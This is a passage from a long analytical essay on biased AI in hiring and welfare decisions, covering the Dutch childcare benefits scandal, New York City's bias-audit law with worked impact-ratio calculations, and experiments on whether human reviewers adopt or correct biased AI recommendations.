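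The officials' findings went back into the model as new examples, which could have entrenched its bias. According to the ministry, however, the nationality indicator lost its predictive value as officials approved more claims from non-Dutch parents, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The manual checks therefore helped to correct the system without any official having to notice that it was biased, but this took more than five years. The deputy national ombudsman had questioned the indicator in 2013 and, after hearing the office's explanation, concluded that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in their effects.

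In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the office's use of nationality as an indicator was discriminatory, and also unlawful because the office could have used less intrusive data. It reached the same conclusion about the use of nationality in searches for organised fraud, where staff had requested the data themselves. The authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). The ministry acknowledged that poor, single and non-Dutch parents were over-represented among the highest scores. It attributed this partly to demographics, since poorer families receive the largest benefits, but said it could not rule out bias. It also admitted that the office had evaluated the model's technical workings without thinking enough about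 its output as a whole.

A parliamentary committee called the injustice to parents unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. But the model was only one cause. Amnesty International also lists harsh rules, unjustified accusations and officials' refusal to explain their decisions. According to the data protection authority, the model sent officials the 100 highest-scoring claims each month. At that rate it would have selected about 8,000 claims in all, but 42,000 parents had come forward as victims by June 2021. The comparison is rough, because the ministry says the monthly number varied with the staff available, but it suggests that many families were harmed in other ways.

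As support for Green's argument, the case is strong evidence that a person can examine every flagged file and leave the bias intact. It is weaker evidence that review can't work, because nobody had asked these officials to judge the model or given them the means to do so. The officials were also not the model's moral crumple zone, since the fine and the resignations fell on ministers and the parents suffered most of the harm.

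The dispute over such systems continues in the Netherlands. In May, a state commission on discrimination called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling, according to University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission repeated the call in its final report, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. The government has been more cautious. DutchNews' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reports that the home affairs minister refused to make the commission's self-assessment compulsory for public bodies, although parliament had passed a motion in favour of its use.

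### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm and then win public approval before using it. He does not want to remove reviewers and let the software decide.

The justification must first show that the agency should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police, no matter how accurate the software becomes. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders must be able to inspect its code and training data.

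| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing this first in experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would also need to plan how to monitor the system in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Without such evidence, regulators should presume that human oversight doesn't work.

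The agency would then publish its case, and the public or an elected body would accept or reject it. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could adapt the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

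The economist Johannes Walter made a narrower proposal in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. He would have required a test of human oversight for every high-risk use, as part of the checks a system must pass. In its simplest form, the test compares the outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone. If the reviewers fail to prevent harm or introduce new bias, Walter says the law should limit or prohibit their involvement. He presents this as an alternative to abandoning oversight, a position he attributes to Green, but Green also rejects abandoning it. Walter considers only whether review works, while Green also considers whether the agency should use the algorithm at all and would give the public a veto.

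Walter's test would detect the hypothetical reviewers whose selective overrides left group B worse off relative to group A than the AI alone did. It might have missed the Dutch problem, because officials there released correct claims that the model had flagged, and a comparison limited to flagged claims could have made their work look successful. The test would also have to count who was checked.

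The final AI Act requires neither a test of this kind nor a public vote.

### How well the replies hold up

Much of Green's evidence that people misjudge predictions comes from experiments with lay volunteers, and all of it predates the language models that now write summaries and drafts. Defenders of human review can fairly object on both grounds. But his evidence on police and judges comes from professionals at work, and research has found automation bias in experts too.

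Newer tools don't obviously make the reviewer's job easier, either. If a system makes fewer mistakes, its reviewers get less practice at spotting them. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola describes his research, in which people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then missed even obvious errors. Later experiments, such as Wilson and Caliskan's with biased résumé advice, test this directly with bias.

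The objection weakens Green's strongest wording more than his proposal. He says that people are "unable" to perform the desired oversight, yet he cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Walter uses the same study to argue that oversight has value. Green's evidence supports the claim that review is unreliable, which is enough to justify testing it before relying on it.

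Whether weak review is better than none depends on what would happen without it. If an employer is going to use the software anyway, a reviewer who catches one in twenty biased rejections is worth having, as long as her other overrides don't favour one group. But if the software is approved only because review is promised, then without that promise it wouldn't be used at all. Green makes a good case that this is what happened in *Loomis*. He doesn't show how common such decisions are, and requiring review may sometimes discourage adoption by making it more expensive. So weak review can be worth keeping for systems already in use, but it isn't a reason to approve new ones.

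Public approval is the weakest part of Green's plan. It would be slow, though he might accept the delay for the sake of caution. A model that keeps learning, like the Dutch one, could also change substantially after the vote, and a majority may approve a system whose errors fall on a minority. The Dutch benefits office turned towards fighting fraud from 2011 partly because of political choices, and a vote in 2013 might well not have stopped the model. Demanding evidence first might have done more, since Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model.

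Private hiring and lending also have no equivalent of city council approval. The 156 employers in the pymetrics data had no public body to vote on their software, and it is hard to see who would examine thousands of such purchases. This objection applies to the public vote but not to the duty to produce evidence, which a law could impose on a bank as easily as on a welfare office. Walter's version would have imposed that duty for every high-risk use.

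In the United States, the argument in 2026 is mostly about what public agencies must do besides keeping a person involved. Spatola writes that human review is becoming the default safeguard, both in the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and in state legislation. Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building stronger rules for their agencies, with some combination of AI system inventories, impact assessments and human review. He considers this real progress, and it overlaps with the first stage of Green's plan. But he worries that oversight will become "procedural theater", in which officials check whether an agency has disclosed its system, completed an assessment and named a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer has the time or the incentive to disagree.

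Spatola wants to repair human review and doesn't ask for a public veto. He wants agencies to check whether scrutiny is realistic under time pressure, and whether staff can still detect failures after long exposure to the system. The second check requires more than a trial before launch. If vigilance fades as people come to trust a tool, reviewers who pass that trial could fail it a year later, so the agency would have to keep repeating it for as long as it used the system.

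## The case for auditing the AI system and its results

The main argument for auditing an AI system is that fixing it may be easier than continually retesting its reviewers, if they grow less vigilant as they come to trust it. A developer who removes the bias from a model helps everyone it later assesses, at every employer that uses it, and not only the one applicant whose biased recommendation a recruiter catches.

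The argument is strongest where operators usually follow the AI. In the earlier hypothetical, even-handed reviewers who followed a biased system in 80% of cases ended up with an impact ratio of 0.67. If the developer corrects the model so that it recommends 40% of each group, the ratio rises to 1.00 without any change by the reviewers.

A fair system might even offset the reviewers' own bias. Suppose reviewers working alone would select 45% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.78. If the system recommends 40% of each group and reviewers follow it in 80% of cases, they select 41% of A and 39% of B, and the ratio rises to 0.95. This assumes that they follow the system equally often for both groups, which would not hold under selective adherence. However, at least one experiment has found that a fair AI can reduce gender bias in people's decisions.

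An audit only measures bias, however. Applicants benefit only if someone then changes the model or stops using it.

### How an audit works

An auditor starts with records of the system's results for everyone it assessed, not only the people it recommended. If the system is too new to have such records, the auditor can use test data, such as invented applications. The auditor then sorts people by group and calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio.

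New York City law requires this method for hiring software. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021), an auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The combinations matter because a tool could have acceptable ratios for women and for Black applicants overall and still reject a disproportionate number of Black women.

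Suppose a system selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But chance could also produce a gap of this size. To check, the auditor can divide the gap by the variation that chance alone would typically cause:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the overall selection rate, 105 out of 400, or 26.25%. The gap is 0.075 and the typical variation is about 0.044, so z is about 1.7, below the 1.96 needed for significance by the usual 5% standard. A system that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time.

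With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.75, but z rises to about 5.4, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | z | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 0.75 | Fails | 1.7 | No |
| 600 of 2,000 | 450 of 2,000 | 0.75 | Fails | 5.4 | Yes |
| 600 of 2,000 | 540 of 2,000 | 0.90 | Passes | 2.1 | Yes |

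The third row shows why a large employer shouldn't rely on the four-fifths rule alone. The system passes, but the gap is probably not due to chance, and about 60 women missed out on an interview because of it. The ratio measures how large a gap is, and the significance test measures how easily chance could explain it. Neither can rule out a relevant reason for the gap. That would take data on job performance or a test like Rickman's.

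Ratios for very small groups can be almost meaningless. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they still publish the group's numbers. This avoids false alarms, but the smallest groups may never get a proper check.

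Tools that give scores raise another problem, because the auditor has to decide what counts as being selected. New York's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 16 are men and 4 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

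### Why an audit needs two measurements

To find out what operators do with a biased output, an auditor has to measure both the AI's recommendations and the final decisions about the same people, including those whose cases no operator looked at. The table shows how to interpret different pairs of impact ratios.

| Ratio in the AI's recommendations | Ratio in the final decisions | Effect of the operators |
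|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | They left the gap as it was |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | They narrowed it |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | They widened it |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | They created a gap that the AI didn't have |

An employer that measured only its final decisions might be satisfied with a ratio of 0.90 and never learn that its recruiters were compensating for biased software. If those recruiters left or became busier, the ratio could fall back towards 0.75. If the employer measured only the software, it might be satisfied with 1.00 while its recruiters were overriding recommendations mainly when the candidate was a woman, a problem that replacing the software wouldn't fix.

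New York's law doesn't clearly require both measurements. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves open whether an audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process, or part of it. The city defines a selection rate as either the share of applicants the tool puts in a category or the share who move forward in the hiring process. Two employers with the same software and the same results could therefore publish different ratios, and a reader might not know why.

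### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to enforce mandatory bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the developer. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of noncompliant use counts as a separate violation.

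The law doesn't require the employer to do anything about a bad result. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply and the published figure might help a rejected applicant sue. Illinois has taken a more direct approach. Its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026).

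New York's audits also don't have to cover age, so they would provide no evidence on age discrimination, the main claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. Nor do they have to cover software that searches old résumés for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied for the job. A feature like Workday's Fetch might therefore need no audit when employers use it this way.

The largest exemption depends on human involvement. The law covers a tool only if it is used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and the recruiter's opinion equal weight doesn't need an audit.

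A human reviewer can therefore take software outside the audit requirement, much as a token reviewer might take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But a company's policy might describe a score as one factor among several while recruiters follow it nine times out of ten. To find out, the employer would have to compare the software's recommendations with final decisions, which is part of the audit.

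### What employers published

Few employers appear to have published audits. In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), searching for the required documents from 391 employers and spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

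The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. They might have had no such tool, decided that theirs was exempt, or put the report where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this *null compliance*, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no visible report is violating the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

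Published impact ratios will make hiring software look fairer than it is if employers with bad results tend to keep them private. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers could have a financial reason not to publish, since Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more.

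For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits that employers and developers had published by November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, a worse result than in the earlier, smaller collection. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, some for very small groups, so one may fall below 0.8 by chance. The city hasn't set a standard for statistical significance, so readers can't assume that an auditor has ruled out chance.

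Some of the data were also poor. About one report in six used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores cannot measure how the tool treats real applicants. Reports based on real applicants could combine data from several employers and different kinds of job. The Stanford hiring study found that this can hide gaps in individual positions.

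Missing information about race or sex was even more common, affecting 83% of the audits, and it can change the results substantially. Suppose that, in addition to the 200 men and 200 women in the worked example, the system assessed 50 people who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the system rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 250, or 18%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. If all 50 were women and the system selected them, the ratio would be 1.27, and men would be the disadvantaged group.

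Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the figure was 28%. The city doesn't let auditors fill the gap by guessing people's race or sex from other information.

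### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In testimony on another bill, the department said it had received few complaints about Local Law 144 and was taking an "education-first approach". But rejected applicants may not know that an employer used a tool, let alone that the tool needed an audit, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying.

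People also had trouble getting complaints to the department. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer.

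The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the quality of their data. Even this review may have missed the worst cases, because the department had taken the companies from research on employers that had already published audits, which excluded those that had published none.

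The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt expect enforcement to become more structured, though they work for DCI, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect more enforcement.

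The department may become stricter for other reasons. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across the department's work under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The rules on bias audits seem likely to stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists plans for new rules on hidden fees and subscriptions, but no changes to the audit rules.

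New York's experience is therefore a poor test of whether audits reduce bias, because employers could decide they were exempt, the city rarely checked, and nobody had to correct a biased tool. But it does show that having to publish audit results can discourage employers from producing or sharing unfavorable ones. A law could reduce this problem by requiring employers to send every audit to the regulator. Gerchick and colleagues recommend this, along with a public archive that would stop employers from quietly replacing old results.

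### Colorado's repealed duties

Colorado had planned to go further than New York. Its 2024 AI act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems. Deployers would also have had to write impact assessments describing a system's purpose, its risks and the steps taken to limit them. These duties were due to begin on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a law repealing them.

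Supporters of the repeal wanted to reduce the burden on businesses. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* says that the new law removes many of the "more onerous requirements" and gives companies greater clarity. A small company could fairly have wondered how much testing would count as reasonable care. When Polis signed the original act in 2024, he also objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. This objection applies to auditing in general, since an impact ratio measures results, not intent.

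The argument for keeping the duties is that they would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone lost a job or a loan. The replacement law relies more on notices and on human review for people who request it, but a rejected applicant can't see the pattern that an assessment might have revealed. Developers and deployers can still be liable under the state's discrimination laws, so they have some reason to test their systems. Because the 2024 duties never took effect, there is no evidence of what they would have cost or how much discrimination they would have prevented.

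### Sensitive data in the European Union

An auditor can't calculate a selection rate for an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of "special category" data, which include ethnicity, religion and health. An employer might therefore avoid collecting the data that would show whether its software was biased.

The AI Act already let the developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick, the 2026 amendments extend this legal basis more widely, so a bank that bought its hiring software should also be able to process such data for this purpose. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. If not, it must take precautions such as replacing names with codes, limiting who can see or receive the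 data, and deleting the data promptly.

This removes a legal obstacle, but applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity, as many in New York did. Some may reasonably worry that an employer will use the information against them. The amendments also create no duty to look for bias, so they mainly help organisations that already want to do so.

### Using audits to direct human review

An impact ratio can show that a system rejects too many women, but not which rejections a reviewer should reconsider. If only a few rejections in a thousand are due to bias, a reviewer who checks cases at random will mostly find nothing wrong. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes scoring each decision for bias so that reviewers can begin with the most suspicious ones.

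The method changes a candidate's protected characteristics, such as sex and race, to those of the more favoured group, leaves qualifications such as education unchanged, and runs the same system again. The difference between the two scores is the estimated effect of the protected characteristics. In one of Barach's examples, the system rejected a woman with a score of 28.1, but the change raised her score to 66.3, enough for her to advance. Barach counts rejected candidates as harmed if the change would let them advance.

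Barach tested the method on 14,653 records, of which 0.9%, or about 130 people, counted as harmed. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions with the largest score differences, about 730 cases, would find 55% of the harmed people, or roughly 70. If they chose the same number of cases at random, or chose people because they belonged to a disadvantaged group, they would find 6%, or about 8. To find 80% of the harmed people with the method, they would have to check 34% of all decisions.

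The records came from Adult, a public set of US census data, rather than from job applicants. Barach treated an income above $50,000 as equivalent to advancing in a hiring process. He also trained the model himself and gave it each person's sex and race and whether they were over 40. Because he defined harm using the same rescoring that ranked the cases, the 55% doesn't show how many wrongly rejected people an independent check would find.

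The method may work less well on real hiring software, which often doesn't receive a candidate's race or sex. The pymetrics models didn't, so an auditor would first have to work out which patterns of play stood in for race. Barach accepts that his method misses proxies that nobody has identified. Even in his own test, reversing every decision the method flagged raised the impact ratio for women from 0.08 to only 0.45, because features he treated as legitimate, such as education and working hours, also differed between the sexes.

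Still, the method gives a recruiter a specific reason to recheck a rejection that seems sound on its own. Barach recommends sending flagged cases to a person rather than correcting them automatically, because the method can be wrong. But no recruiters took part in the test, so we don't know whether recruiters given a list of flagged cases would correctly choose which decisions to reverse.

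## Do people adopt a biased recommendation, and does the bias last?

A list of suspicious rejections helps applicants only if the recruiter is willing and able to disagree with the software. All human review depends on this, so the three policy positions divide over whether people adopt biased recommendations. If people mostly adopt them, requiring review protects few applicants, and correcting the software does more good. If people mostly decide for themselves, review is more likely to stop the software's bias, but a deployer gains less from correcting the software because its staff will keep their existing biases.

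It also matters whether the bias lasts. An employer can switch off software it finds to be biased, but if recruiters have already learned the bias, their unaided decisions will still contain it. A developer who trains a new model on those decisions may then build the bias in again. An audit of the software alone would miss the bias in the recruiters' decisions, and a reviewer who had learned the bias from the software would be poor at catching it in the software's recommendations.

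Controlled experiments suit these questions because the researcher decides who sees which recommendation. These experiments show that people can pick up bias from an AI system, but the effect ranges from very large to barely noticeable. The largest effect was found among participants who were mostly not hiring professionals.

### Screening résumés with a biased AI

That large effect comes from Wilson and Caliskan's résumé experiment, which Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) report in full in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They analysed how 528 people in the United States chose candidates in 1,526 hiring scenarios covering 16 occupations. Eight of the occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

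In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth had a work history from a different occupation, so that the researchers could discard the choices of participants who weren't paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and their student and heritage organisations signalled their race.

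Only four candidates were qualified, two from each group, so anyone who chose three of them had to take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got two places.

Every participant made the first choice without AI. They then completed three more scenarios in random order, one with neutral recommendations, one with moderately biased recommendations and one with severely biased recommendations. The neutral system recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. The severely biased system recommended two candidates from the same group. For moderate bias, the researchers ran résumés through three real language models and copied the rate at which those models preferred White candidates. They also applied that rate in favour of the other group to see how people would respond.

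The table shows how often White candidates got two of the three places and, beside each figure, how often the AI favoured White candidates.

| AI recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | People, well-paid jobs | AI, poorly paid jobs | People, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
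| Severely favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants who saw no recommendations, or neutral ones, treated the groups about equally. Those who saw moderately biased recommendations chose the AI's preferred group at a rate that didn't differ significantly from the AI's. Those who saw severely biased ones favoured that group slightly less often than the AI did, but still gave it two places between 85% and 91% of the time. This held whichever group the AI favoured. Some of the effects of moderate bias are less certain, because three of the 16 comparisons with no advice or neutral advice weren't statistically significant, and all three involved moderate bias.

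We can convert these percentages into each candidate's chance of an interview. White candidates got two interview places in 90.4% of choices and one in the rest when the AI severely favoured them for well-paid jobs. Each White candidate had a 95% chance of an interview and each of the others had a 55% chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. Without AI, the ratio was 0.99. The moderate bias, which came from real models, produced a ratio of 0.71, also below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio could not fall below 0.50, because the study's design always gave the other group at least one place.

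We can also estimate how often participants followed the advice if we assume that they did so in a share *f* of cases and otherwise chose as they did without AI. For well-paid jobs and severe bias, *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.493 = 0.904, so *f* is about 0.81, close to the 80% assumed in the earlier hypothetical example. For poorly paid jobs, *f* is between 0.67 and 0.74.

A low opinion of the AI only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when a severely biased AI recommended the other candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3% when it contradicted them. Perhaps people resist a bias more easily if they recognise it. These results were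 exploratory, as was the finding that hiring experience didn't help predict who followed the AI. Taking an implicit association test beforehand did seem to make some difference.

### When following the AI costs nothing

To match the qualified candidates as closely as they could, Wilson and colleagues generated eight work histories for each occupation, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The match is approximate because each history received only about five ratings.

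Because the candidates were equal, a consistent preference for one group can't be due to merit. But this also meant that participants never had to choose a worse candidate to follow the AI. They had to choose someone, and could reasonably use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have rejected a clearly better candidate because the AI had rated that candidate lower.

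Participants usually avoided the unqualified fifth candidate, and the researchers discarded the 15% of choices that included him. We can't answer the question from these results either, because the AI never recommended him and nobody had to choose between its advice and the evidence of a bad résumé.

Participants also had little chance to discover the bias, because each saw only one set of severely biased recommendations. A fair system that picked two of the four equal candidates at random would pick both White candidates one time in six, so even an alert participant had no good reason to suspect bias.

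The result probably applies best to crowded applicant pools, where many people are nearly equal and a recruiter needs some way to choose among them. Such near-ties may be common in pools as large as those in the pymetrics data. The result is a weaker guide to cases where a professional can see that the software is wrong.

### Recruiters and bankers with money at stake

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment in which participants could lose money by choosing badly (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). It recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most were experienced, and 44% had worked in their field for more than five years.

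The applicants were real people too. The researchers asked 528 members of the public to do two tasks. In the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending task, they imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

The researchers then trained models to predict how each applicant would do. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a short questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The discriminatory models also used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

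Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw grades from a fair system, and 477 saw grades from a discriminatory one. The researchers explained that relying on the discriminatory system could lead to discrimination. They also paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done.

The professionals made little use of the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Assuming they would otherwise have split evenly, they followed the advice in about 10% of cases, compared with 81% for well-paid jobs in the résumé experiment. If the even-handed reviewers in the hypothetical example followed the AI's advice 10% of the time, their impact ratio would be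 0.95 and they would pass on very little of its bias.

This independence didn't improve their choices. Bankers who saw the discriminatory system's grades chose applicants who repaid 110 points on average, when following the system would have earned them 120. Recruiters in the same position chose applicants who completed 60 sums, compared with 65 for the applicants the system preferred. Professionals without AI did no better than picking applicants at random. The system's advantage may be somewhat inflated because the researchers didn't test the models on a separate set of applicants.

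### Two summaries of the same result

The EU Policy Lab, the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, published two summaries that seem to contradict each other. *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow an AI's advice whether or not its developers had programmed it to be fair.

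The 2024 summary correctly reports that the 55% rate was low, and the 2025 summary correctly reports that it was the same for both systems. But someone who read only the 2025 summary might think the overseers were obedient, and someone who read only the 2024 summary might conclude that the AI made no difference.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. When two applicants differed only in gender, the woman had about a 54% chance of being selected. This preference disappeared with the fair system, but nationality bias changed little. The discriminatory system shifted choices towards men and also reduced the chances of Italian applicants.

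Advice that people mostly ignore can still change the outcome. Suppose professionals working alone choose the woman in 54% of mixed pairs. They then see a system that always recommends the man, follow it in 10% of cases, and otherwise choose as before. The woman's share falls to 0.9 × 54%, or 48.6%, which turns a preference for women into a slight preference for men. The real system didn't always recommend the man, but a small push in a consistent direction can have the same kind of effect.

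It is less clear how far the discriminatory system pushed the professionals. The conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against women. The results chapter of the longer publication reports that discrimination against men decreased, with a reversal only among male professionals. The two accounts agree on the direction of the change but differ on whether women ended up worse off than men.

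### The professionals' own preferences

Before choosing, the professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

Gaudeul and colleagues checked whether accurate, unbiased advice helps prejudiced managers discriminate more precisely, and found no clear sign that it does. The economist T. A. Khan had suggested that it could. For example, suppose a manager will hire a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. Her true quality is 7 and his is 6. Without AI, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. A perfect AI would reveal the one-point difference, and the manager would hire the man.

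The evidence on selective adherence is mixed. The discriminatory system pushed male professionals further towards men than it pushed female professionals, as selective adherence would predict. For nationality, Gaudeul and colleagues describe a larger shift among Italians in one passage and among Germans in another. Only a larger shift among Germans would fit selective adherence, since Germans already tended to prefer Germans.

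The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. Most had no objection to using AI at work, but they thought they were better than software at judging individual circumstances and qualities that are hard to score. They wanted to know when they should override a recommendation and whether their past decisions had turned out well.

They also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it matched company strategy. One banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Reviewers like these may recognise bias and still let it through, which is a different problem from automation bias. Teaching them to detect bias would do little good unless their employer also wanted them to act on it.

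Thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is. People's accounts of their own decisions may also be inaccurate. In the main experiment, professionals who reported relying on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. They also rated the fair and discriminatory systems as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them how each one worked.

### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

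Neither experiment tested whether bias lasts. Wilson's participants always made their unaided choice first, and the Joint Research Centre gave each professional the same kind of support throughout.

Vicente and Matute (2023) did test this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue and decided whether each showed a fictional disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Every image contained 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that more dark cells than light meant disease, and the other half learned the opposite. They did a practice round to check that they understood.

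The first experiment involved 169 psychology students. About half saw an AI's diagnosis above each of 60 images, and the rest worked without the AI. The AI was right about 50 images and wrong about the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. These ten images appeared only after the first ten trials, so that participants had time to develop some trust in the AI.

On those ten images, students with the AI made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for students without it. The students with the AI therefore copied some of its mistakes even though they knew the correct rule and could see the evidence. But they got more than three-quarters of the misleading cases right. By the same calculation as before, they followed the wrong advice in about 16% of cases.

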